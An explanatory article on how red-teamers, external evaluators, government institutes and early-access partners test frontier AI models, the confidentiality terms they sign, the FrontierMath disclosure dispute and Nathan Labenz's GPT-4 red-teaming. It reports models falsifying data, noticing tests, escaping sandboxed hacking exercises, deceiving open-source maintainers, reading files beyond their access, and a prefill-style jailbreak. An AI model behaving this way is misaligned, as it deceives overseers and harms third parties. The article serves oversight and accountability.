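# Outside testers and early-access partners as witnesses to AI failures

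## Who sees an AI model before the public does

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, usually let selected outsiders use a model in the weeks or months before its release. Some of these outsiders try to break the model. Others measure what it can do, build products on it, make art with it or prepare to write about it. Any of them may witness failures that the developer would rather not publicize. Whether they act as a check on the developer depends a good deal on which version they see, for how long and on what terms.

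### From training to release

Training a language model takes two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints. Developers also make variants that they never release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers use such versions to find out what a model can do when it never refuses.

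A system card is the developer's report on a model's testing and risks, usually published at release. Outsiders' findings often reach the public mainly through this report, so the developer commonly writes the first account of what the outsiders saw.

A snapshot is an unfinished version of a model. Later training may remove a fault that a tester reported, or introduce a new one after testing ends. A developer can therefore often answer, truthfully, that the model a tester criticised is not the one it released.

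Outsiders get access to a model at several points. Red-teamers may start testing early checkpoints months before release, while specialist organisations sometimes get a nearly finished model for a few days. This testing is called pre-deployment evaluation, and developers do most of it themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Developers may then release the model in stages. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first and ChatGPT's paying users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

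### Red-teamers

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the military and computer security. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". In most exercises, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them the system, ask them to make it misbehave, and use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones.

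OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records that more than 100 external red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, tested snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. Their fields ranged from cybersecurity and child safety to law and linguistics. The first of four phases had only 10 testers, and those in the last used the iPhone app as an ordinary customer would. OpenAI wanted them to find risks it had not thought of, and it then turned the risks they found into repeatable measurements. It recruits many such testers through a standing network of experts and pays them for the projects they join. Anthropic also uses crowd workers, hired through data-work platforms, for some of its adversarial testing.

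In practice, red-teamers mostly type prompts and read the answers, which Singh and colleagues argue is too narrow. Red teams in other fields also examine the organisation that built the system, because many failures start there. The narrow focus also makes concealment harder to detect, because red-teamers learn what the model does wrong but rarely learn whether the developer already knew or what it decided to do about their report.

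### External evaluators

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that measures a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. OpenAI named several in its answers to a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). They included METR, which measures how much work a model can do on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The survey form also had an option for companies that had used outside testers but preferred not to identify them, in which case the public would not know whom to ask.

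Evaluators generally see more than red-teamers do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators of GPT-5 got early checkpoints, some of the company's own test results and, for biology and hacking, models with and without safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Some misbehaviour is visible only there. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test, known as sandbagging, gets the same poor score as a model that cannot do the task.

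When OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, it asked outside assessors to criticise its methods over several weeks, since few of them could have afforded to run the experiments themselves. It has also invited scientists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate, in surveys, how much the answers would help a novice.

Outside testers sometimes have only a few days with a model. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor. At the highest reasoning setting, however, the model remarked in about half of all samples that it might be being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise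 would. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three functions for outside evaluators: confirming the developer's tests, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that it lacks. Each of these can reveal a hidden failure, but the developer is the client in all three, and none includes telling the public.

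### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both began as "AI safety institutes" and took their present names in 2025. They are publicly funded, so they need only the companies' models, not their fees. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's August 2024 agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

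Like the private evaluators, the institutes check whether models can help with weapons, hack, or get around weak safeguards and, more recently, whether they exceed their instructions. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, though the model could not reach any real systems. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as offering harmful code to an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its maintainers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these figures in its system card, which shows that a developer can help make outside testers' unflattering results public.

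Voluntary access can also stop. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. A year later, it declined to give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

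### Customers, artists and invited developers

The remaining outsiders are early-access partners. These are customers, artists, developers or reviewers who get a model before the public does, usually to build on it, give feedback or help promote it. Finding faults is at most part of their job.

Early access can extend to many business customers. Anthropic decided not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, and instead used it in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts their number at about 150 organisations from April 2026. Such partners use a model for real work over weeks or months, which can reveal faults that a three-day test would miss. They are also clients with products of their own to sell, and the feedback made public at a launch tends to be favourable.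 For example, testers found that the newest models "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Artists and film-makers get early access to models that make pictures or video. In 2024, OpenAI gave a group of them free early access to Sora, its video generator. The company hoped for feedback, but the role was unpaid. Software developers and reviewers often get a new model days or weeks before launch, usually on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time. Their reward is usually the access itself.

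OpenAI has also invited safety researchers with no existing contract to apply for early access to its next models. Under *Early access for safety testing*, which accepted applications until 10 January 2025, they could build new evaluations and stage controlled demonstrations of serious harm. OpenAI said the scheme did not replace its formal testing.

### Confidentiality and concealment

Many of these people sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. OpenAI requires its third-party assessors to sign one and reviews what they write before they publish it.

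This kind of secrecy can be proper. During its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the model could break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system through previously unknown flaws. It disclosed this publicly and explained the attacks to the software's maintainers. It withheld the product names and attack details from the public because the flaws might not yet be fixed. Readers of the system card still learn the important fact that the model can carry out such attacks.

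Concealment is knowingly withholding information about a failure, or minimising it, when users, regulators or the public have reason to know. A company would be concealing a failure if its testers reported that its chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves, and it released the chatbot unchanged and announced that outside experts had found no serious problems. Disclosing what the testers found would help parents without helping attackers.

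The same NDA can cover both cases, and they look alike to the public, who can see only that some information may be missing. The tester is one of the few people who know what that information is.

### What an outsider needs in order to be a check

An outsider can stop a developer from hiding a failure only if they see the failure, are free and willing to report it, reach someone who can act on it, and are believed.

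Outside testers have trouble examining a model that keeps changing. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out, so it could not tell whether the jailbreak still worked.

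A tester whose contract and the law allow them to report failures may still hold back because they want to be invited again. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so the same evaluators and developers keep dealing with each other. Ticong notes that AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. No public evidence shows that the report caused the exclusion, but an evaluator with fewer resources than a government might still hesitate to report similar findings after reading about it.

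A report also has to reach someone who can act on it in time. The developer can retrain the model or delay it, a regulator may be able to compel a change, and a journalist can at least warn users. An OpenAI model took two of the 19 actions, and AISI told the company about them on 3 August 2026. On 29 July, Irregular had reported a separate incident in which a model broke into a real website during an exercise that was meant to be sealed. Irregular reported it although it had reason to be embarrassed, since its own misconfigured test had let the model onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) published an account of both on 4 August.

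Outside testers need evidence to be believed, and the developer usually has more of it. The developer can say that the tester used an old snapshot or that the test was unrealistic. OpenAI stressed that the incidents at AISI and Irregular involved reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. That was accurate, but a company with something to hide would say the same. The developer may also be the one who rates an incident's severity. When an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, Anthropic disclosed the incident in its system card and rated it "low severity". Anyone disputing that rating would need the logs or a second witness.

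## What testers sign: OpenAI's published terms and the FrontierMath agreement

A tester who disagrees with a developer's account of a failure can publicly correct it only if their contract allows. These contracts are rarely public, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from the agreements it signs with outsiders who test its models before release.

The excerpts appear to come from at least two different agreements. One calls the tester a "Supplier", as if OpenAI were buying a service, while the other uses "Researcher" and gives them more freedom to publish. OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative and did not say who had signed which version. The full contracts may also contain terms that OpenAI left out.

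### The supplier terms

A supplier may use its results for research, teaching or academic publication, but only non-commercially and without revealing OpenAI's confidential information. It must also send the work to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". The supplier needs this approval even if it has removed every confidential detail, and it cannot publish until OpenAI replies. The excerpt sets no deadline for that reply and lists no grounds for refusal.

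The word "disclosure" extends the rule beyond papers and blog posts. A supplier that describes a failure to a journalist, or to another company's testers, has disclosed it. Some laws protect certain reports to the authorities regardless of any contract, but the excerpts do not refer to those laws.

The terms also don't define "commercial". The ban would presumably stop a security firm from selling a report on the failures it found, but a paid magazine article is harder to classify. In some agreements OpenAI "licenses back" the right to use the results, which implies that OpenAI owns the results and that testers need its permission to use their own work.

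The supplier terms define "Non-Public Models" as models, including versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the supplier proposes to publish. These models, their outputs and anything the supplier discovers by using them are confidential. A finding can therefore stop being confidential once the model is released. But because the definition includes snapshots, releasing a finished model does not end confidentiality for findings about an earlier, unreleased version.

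An ordinary NDA covers what one party tells the other. Another passage in the supplier terms also covers the supplier's "Work Product", meaning the results of its own testing, whether or not the model is public. The supplier must keep these results secret and use them only for the job. The exceptions are information that becomes public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. The excerpt sets no end date for these duties and makes no exception for a failure that could hurt people.

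The contract's terms are also confidential, so a supplier whose report OpenAI had blocked might be unable to explain why it had published nothing. OpenAI's release of the excerpts helped, because outsiders now know that OpenAI has a right of approval, but a supplier may still be unable to confirm that it agreed to one.

Evaluators build their working habits around such obligations. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff refer to the "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interrogations. METR warns them not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, since this could help others infer which models they do have. It also warns them not to bet in public forecasting markets on questions about which they may have inside information. When they comment on AI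 developers, they must use only public information.

Most of this is sensible protection against leaks, since companies would soon stop sharing models with an evaluator that leaked. But a METR employee who had seen something alarming could not even hint at it. The rules discourage casual remarks that no company has a model close to some ability, because listeners might guess what the speaker knows.

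### The researcher terms

Under the researcher terms, information generally stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, but a trade secret stays confidential for as long as it remains one. A trade secret is roughly information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes care to protect. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, so by the time a researcher could publish a finding under this clause, most users might have moved on to another model.

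A more useful exemption lets researchers publish non-commercial research without approval if the information comes from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They still need written approval to publish results from versions that OpenAI never made public. The exemption covers research and academic publications, so a tip to a newspaper may not qualify.

The researcher terms also allow disclosures that a law or court order requires. The researcher must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence. OpenAI may take part in the proceedings.

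Individual red-teamers may have had less freedom than this. OpenAI (2023) told applicants to its red-teaming network that projects often came with NDAs or could stay confidential "for an indefinite period", although membership would not stop them from publishing their other research. OpenAI's December 2024 announcement inviting safety researchers to apply for early access gave no publication terms.

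### One failure under both contracts

A tester might find that a chatbot snapshot tells people with stroke symptoms to go to bed and see how they feel in the morning. If the tester reports this to OpenAI and wants to publish it as non-commercial research, what they may publish depends on which contract they signed and what happens to the snapshot.

| What happens next | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
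|---|---|---|
| (a) OpenAI never releases the snapshot | Nothing without written approval, with no end date | Nothing without written approval for two years, or for longer if the finding is a trade secret |
| (b) OpenAI releases the snapshot unchanged | Still nothing without written approval | The failure, without approval |
| (c) OpenAI fixes the failure and releases the corrected model | Nothing without written approval | How the released model behaves; the snapshot's failure only with approval or after the time limit |
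| (d) A court issues a subpoena, an order to give evidence | The excerpts do not cover this; a subpoena gives no right to publish | The tester may give the court what the law requires, but gains no right to publish it |

Secrecy about a snapshot can do harm even if OpenAI never releases it, because unreleased models can hurt people outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under either contract, a tester who had seen warning signs of this in an unreleased snapshot would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish them.

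The researcher's two-year limit is also less certain than it looks. The two years start at the "disclosure" of the information, which makes sense for a document OpenAI hands over but not for a failure the tester discovers. OpenAI could also argue that an unreleased model's behaviour is a trade secret. A court might well reject that argument if the behaviour in question were a piece of bad medical advice, but the tester would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

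If OpenAI releases the snapshot unchanged, a researcher can publish only if they know this, and OpenAI has that information. The safe course is to repeat the test on the public model, but by then people are already using it and have lost the months of warning that early access could have provided.

A supplier in the same position has less freedom than an ordinary customer, who could find the failure and post it online on launch day. It is unclear whether the supplier could privately repeat the test on the public chatbot. The new result might not count as work product, but the supplier would be using confidential knowledge for something other than the job. If a customer posted the failure first, the exception for public information would probably let the supplier discuss what the customer found.

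Concealment is the greatest concern when OpenAI corrects a model before release. A researcher may publish that the released chatbot gives good advice about strokes, but needs permission to publish that the earlier snapshot gave bad advice. If the correction works, the public loses little. But suppose it works in English and fails in Portuguese. The researcher could publish the Portuguese failure after reproducing it on the public model, but would need approval to add that they had told OpenAI about the same problem in March. Without that fact, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI overlooked the failure or released the model knowing about it.

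A subpoena can bring out the whole history, but someone has to request it. A bereaved family's lawyer would need to suspect that the tester existed and knew something, and confidentiality makes both harder to discover. The supplier excerpts contain no clause on court orders, but this probably matters little, since a private contract does not generally excuse anyone from obeying a court. If the evidence then enters the public record, it is no longer confidential under the supplier terms, although the supplier would still need approval to publish its own report.

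### What the developer's reasons justify

OpenAI says it reviews and approves testers' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It also wants to protect its intellectual property. Reports on tests involving biology or hacking could also teach readers how to do harm. These concerns are real, but they justify some clauses much better than others.

Intellectual property is a good reason to keep training methods, internal documents and unannounced products secret, because a competitor could profit from any of them. It is a weaker reason to keep a failure secret once the model is public, because a competitor can open an account and look for the failure too. The researcher terms reflect this difference, unlike the supplier terms. OpenAI has now published some of its publication terms, so it is also hard to see why such terms should be a trade secret.

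A developer can protect its secrets without controlling the whole report. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's own models would sabotage its work or otherwise act in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the deletions were small and concerned matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. Anthropic marked each deletion in the published version. METR could tell the public that it found the deletions reasonable, and could say which ones affected its assessment.

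Accuracy is a good reason for a developer to see a draft. Testers make mistakes, and the developer may know that a tool was misconfigured or that a low score came from a connection fault. A false alarm about a popular chatbot could frighten people before any correction reached them. But a developer can point out errors without being able to block publication. Charnock and colleagues propose a time-limited factual check and a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether anything removed was important to its conclusions.

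Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR publish a 2026 report without their approval, so developers do not always give less access to testers they cannot overrule. Some developers may still do so for some information.

Dangerous details, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, can stay secret without hiding the fact that the safeguards failed. OpenAI did something similar when it disclosed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability but kept the attack details from the public. In an essay summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute likewise argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while evaluators withhold material such as weapons-related test data and jailbreak techniques.

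Neither of OpenAI's contracts bases confidentiality on how dangerous a finding is. The supplier terms cover harmless findings as well as dangerous ones. Under the researcher terms, confidentiality depends on whether OpenAI has released the model, with no exception for dangerous details. A researcher could therefore publish a working jailbreak for a public model without breaching the confidentiality clause, though other rules might still forbid it. A clause designed mainly to prevent misuse would take into account how dangerous the information was.

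The ban on commercial use has a different purpose. OpenAI pays for much of this work and understandably wants to stop testers from selling the results to its competitors. The ban may also prevent a tester from exaggerating a failure to attract clients. It does not make the results more accurate, and it makes publication less attractive to firms whose business is testing.

When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it does not give those companies a similar veto over publication. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI's engineers check each report for accuracy, then OpenAI reports the flaw privately and usually publishes only with the company's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, the company is unlikely to act, attackers are already exploiting the flaw or disclosure is essential to protect the public interest.

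OpenAI has usually promised those companies nothing, while its testers accept secrecy in exchange for models and documents that nobody else can see. That exchange justifies stricter terms for testers, but it does not explain why the published terms have no exception for when a developer ignores a serious warning, since OpenAI would allow itself to speak in that situation.

### Approval at Anthropic and in bug bounties

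Rights of approval are not new or unique to OpenAI. METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under NDA, and according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. This was one reason METR asked people not to call the work an audit. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

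METR's 2025 review for Anthropic was also under an NDA, and Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic's review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety.

In its published review, METR did write that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. It also described an error that its questions had uncovered. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what the model then does. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

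This is good evidence that a company with a right of approval may allow criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, so the case does not show what would have happened if METR had called the model dangerous. The understanding about conclusions was also informal, and Anthropic could presumably have interpreted it differently in a dispute. METR could publish the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but still not Anthropic's answers. It also got permission before discussing an early version of the model with Apollo Research, which had tested it. If testers need permission to share findings, each may mistake a widespread problem for an isolated one.

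Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can be even stricter. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited vetted experts to look for a universal jailbreak that would make GPT-5 answer forbidden questions about biology. Participants had to sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. GPT-5 was already public by then, so the researcher terms would have allowed non-commercial publication of the same discovery.

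The scheme has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions, on the same confidentiality terms. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its open bounty for safety problems and refers interested researchers to its private campaigns. Someone who wants to be paid for a biological jailbreak therefore has to accept the NDA.

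The winning prompt could help someone make a weapon, so keeping it secret is easy to defend. Secrecy about communications is harder to defend, because a participant who reported a jailbreak in May and found it still working in September could not tell the public, even without revealing any of the prompt. Nobody outside the programme would know if OpenAI were slow to act.

OpenAI treats ordinary security flaws differently. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report them to stay quiet while it works on a fix and promises to agree a timetable for disclosure afterwards. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour. A reasonable argument for the distinction is that a software update can close a security hole for good, while a jailbreak may be adaptable to later models or other companies' models. That argument supports keeping the technique secret for longer, but not keeping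 the failure itself secret indefinitely.

### The FrontierMath agreement

An evaluator's contract can let it publish its results but stop it from disclosing something readers need to know. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of difficult new mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that no model could learn the answers in training.

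OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its new model o3 that December.

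FrontierMath featured prominently in that announcement. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. Epoch now acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

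Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems knew none of this. Some had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told contributors about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

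Epoch's later statement shows that the contract barred it from naming OpenAI in public, but not from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch admitted that it should have told them more systematically. A mathematician with that information could have asked who the company was or declined to take part. Besiroglu also conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

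The secrecy also mattered to readers, because a score of 25% on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen would be stronger evidence of ability than the same score on problems it had. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. A company could still use them to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

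The denial may well be true, but outsiders had no good way to check it. Epoch was still preparing the 50 problems with withheld solutions when it published its explanation, so they could not have served as an independent test when o3's score came out. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded that OpenAI explain its arrangements with Epoch and how it had used the problems. Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it used its access in training o3 but had no answer when the article appeared.

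OpenAI and Epoch kept a conflict of interest from the public, rather than a known danger or a failure of the model, but people needed that information to judge the test. The supplier terms that OpenAI published ten months later could keep similar information from the public, because they make the terms of the agreement confidential.

Epoch contacted the contributors individually to answer their concerns. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems. Epoch's promise does not bind its clients, so if another company asks for secrecy, Epoch will have to either persuade it to change the contract or turn down the money.

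## The GPT-4 red team of 2022 and the tester dismissed from it

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, several dozen outsiders tested it. OpenAI dismissed one of them, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, after hearing that he had been talking about the model to people outside the company.

Labenz told the full story only in November 2023, in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and in a podcast episode. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rebroadcast much of the episode on its own podcast alongside a new interview. Labenz's account is the only source for his private conversations with OpenAI. He names nobody else involved, and neither OpenAI nor its board appears to have responded in public. OpenAI thanked him by name in its *GPT-4 System Card*, which confirms that he was on the red team.

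### From customer to red-teamer

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. OpenAI had few prominent customers in 2022, and Waymark had a record of giving it useful feedback, so in August OpenAI gave Waymark a private preview of a model that did not yet have a name. OpenAI encouraged the customers it invited to try out ideas for new products.

Within hours Labenz was using the model instead of a search engine, and within days he preferred it to visiting a doctor. An OpenAI employee then interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful for office work. Labenz concluded that the company had not grasped what it had built. He asked if there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI let him into the red team's Slack channel.

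He says he dropped everything else and tested the model without pay for about 80 hours a week for two months, which would come to more than 600 hours. The red-teamers in Murgia's (2023) *Financial Times* article, *OpenAI's red team*, spent 10 to 40 hours each, and most were paid about $100 an hour.

Labenz thought the exercise was poor. He says that few testers knew how to get good results from a language model and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. One reported that the model was no better than GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to bad prompting. OpenAI had told the testers not to run benchmarks, but Labenz admits he got around this rule by typing in benchmark questions one at a time.

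### The version that was supposed to refuse

OpenAI had trained the first version using human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. According to Labenz, the ratings rewarded only helpfulness, so the model tried to satisfy every request, however vile. When he posed as an extremist who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, naming them and giving a reason for each.

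OpenAI's own examples support his description. The company reported in the system card that the early model listed ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar and helped a user look for unlicensed guns.

Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse requests in every unsafe category. Labenz asked it how to kill the most people possible, and it refused. He asked again, adding a few words that made it look as if the AI had already agreed to help, and it answered. Language models continue the text they are given, so text that starts with agreement can lead them to answer a request they would otherwise refuse. Labenz says that every simple trick of this kind worked. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, and he sent them screenshots.

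OpenAI confirms that red-teamers used models with unfinished safeguards, but its system card compares only the early model with the released one. The claim that the version in between failed therefore rests on Labenz's account.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release, since even the unrestrained model was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He worried about its successors, because the models seemed to be growing more powerful faster than OpenAI was learning to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing GPT-4, and what it would do if it could not control a stronger model. The staff politely replied that they could not discuss this. In the podcast, he adds that they said they had a plan but could not describe it.

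He told them this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he would have to take his concerns to someone else. As he remembers it, they neither forbade nor approved this.

### The board member

Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4 until he described it to them. They advised him to go to OpenAI's board rather than the press. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and several of its members were known for taking the dangers of AI seriously. His friends put him in touch with one of them.

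The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, though they felt sure they could get access. Labenz was appalled, since he had been using it for over two months, at first only as a customer. He urged the board member to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up, and they promised to look into it. Labenz acknowledges that his memory of the conversation may be distorted because he has gone over it so often.

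Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team called Labenz to a video meeting and ended his participation. Another red-teamer had reported him. Labenz believes this person feared that spreading news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote to him that they had learned he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would pursue the matter internally. In his essay, Labenz also says OpenAI's staff had told the board member not to trust him. He does not say how he knows this and may have inferred it from the message.

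It is also unclear how much the staff knew when they decided to remove Labenz. In the essay, the other red-teamer told OpenAI about a conversation with him. In the podcast, the red-teamer warned the company that Labenz was considering taking his concerns further. The staff complained that Labenz had talked to outsiders. He recalls telling them during the meeting that he had been in touch with a board member, so they may have made their decision before they knew that.

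### A year of silence

Labenz thought about going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reassured him. It ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Users soon found ways around its safeguards, but the safeguards held up much better than the ones he had tested. He wrote to congratulate OpenAI. In a later message, he urged it to tell red-teamers more about its plans. He argued that showing people disturbing behaviour and then telling them nothing was bad for their mental health and might radicalise some of them. OpenAI replied that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently.

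He says he did not tell the public because he thought any account of his dismissal would look like an attack on OpenAI, and because he did not want to advertise criminal uses of its models. He was also afraid of damaging his relationship with the company. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, which his colleagues were proud of, and he felt he had already experienced some "tit for tat". He does not claim that OpenAI threatened him or Waymark.

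Labenz changed his mind when the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Labenz thought the board member's unfamiliarity with GPT-4 might be an example of what the board meant, but he doubted that his own complaint had led to the dismissal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, warned listeners that almost everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific safety disagreement. Altman returned to his job within days.

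Labenz's verdict on OpenAI was favourable. He praised it for committing a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, and for promising, along with other companies, to let independent testers examine its models. He now thought he had seen only a narrow part of OpenAI's safety work in 2022. His praise makes it harder to dismiss him as a man with a grudge, but he still had business reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

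His one remaining complaint was about a prompt he had written as a red-teamer. It told the model to play a criminal who must trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name without arousing suspicion, or go to jail. This is spear phishing, which is fraud aimed at a particular person. He says every version of GPT-4 obeyed the prompt until November 2023, when a new version refused it but still complied if he worded the request less blatantly. He reported the problem after every update, and OpenAI thanked him for the feedback.

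### How many testers there were

Labenz says the red team had about 30 people, only half of them active. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts, and Murgia also gives the number as 50. The system card's acknowledgements list 41.

All these numbers could be right. Labenz saw one Slack channel for two months and was out of the project by about the end of October, while OpenAI began recruiting in August and was still testing in March. OpenAI's total may also include specialists who never used the channel, such as the security experts it hired to look for software flaws, and some testers may not have wanted to be named. Labenz's criticism that the team was small and half-hearted is therefore best read as describing the first few months.

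### What the other testers could say

Once GPT-4 was public, many red-teamers talked about it openly, and Murgia interviewed more than a dozen. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, who had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a new compound that could act as a nerve agent and found somewhere to have it made. White said there was a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry.

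The system card describes a similar experiment by an unnamed tester, who started from a leukaemia drug, used GPT-4 to find related compounds for sale, and ordered one. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the chemical arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI pointed out that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Even so, the story White told a newspaper was more alarming than the example OpenAI chose to print.

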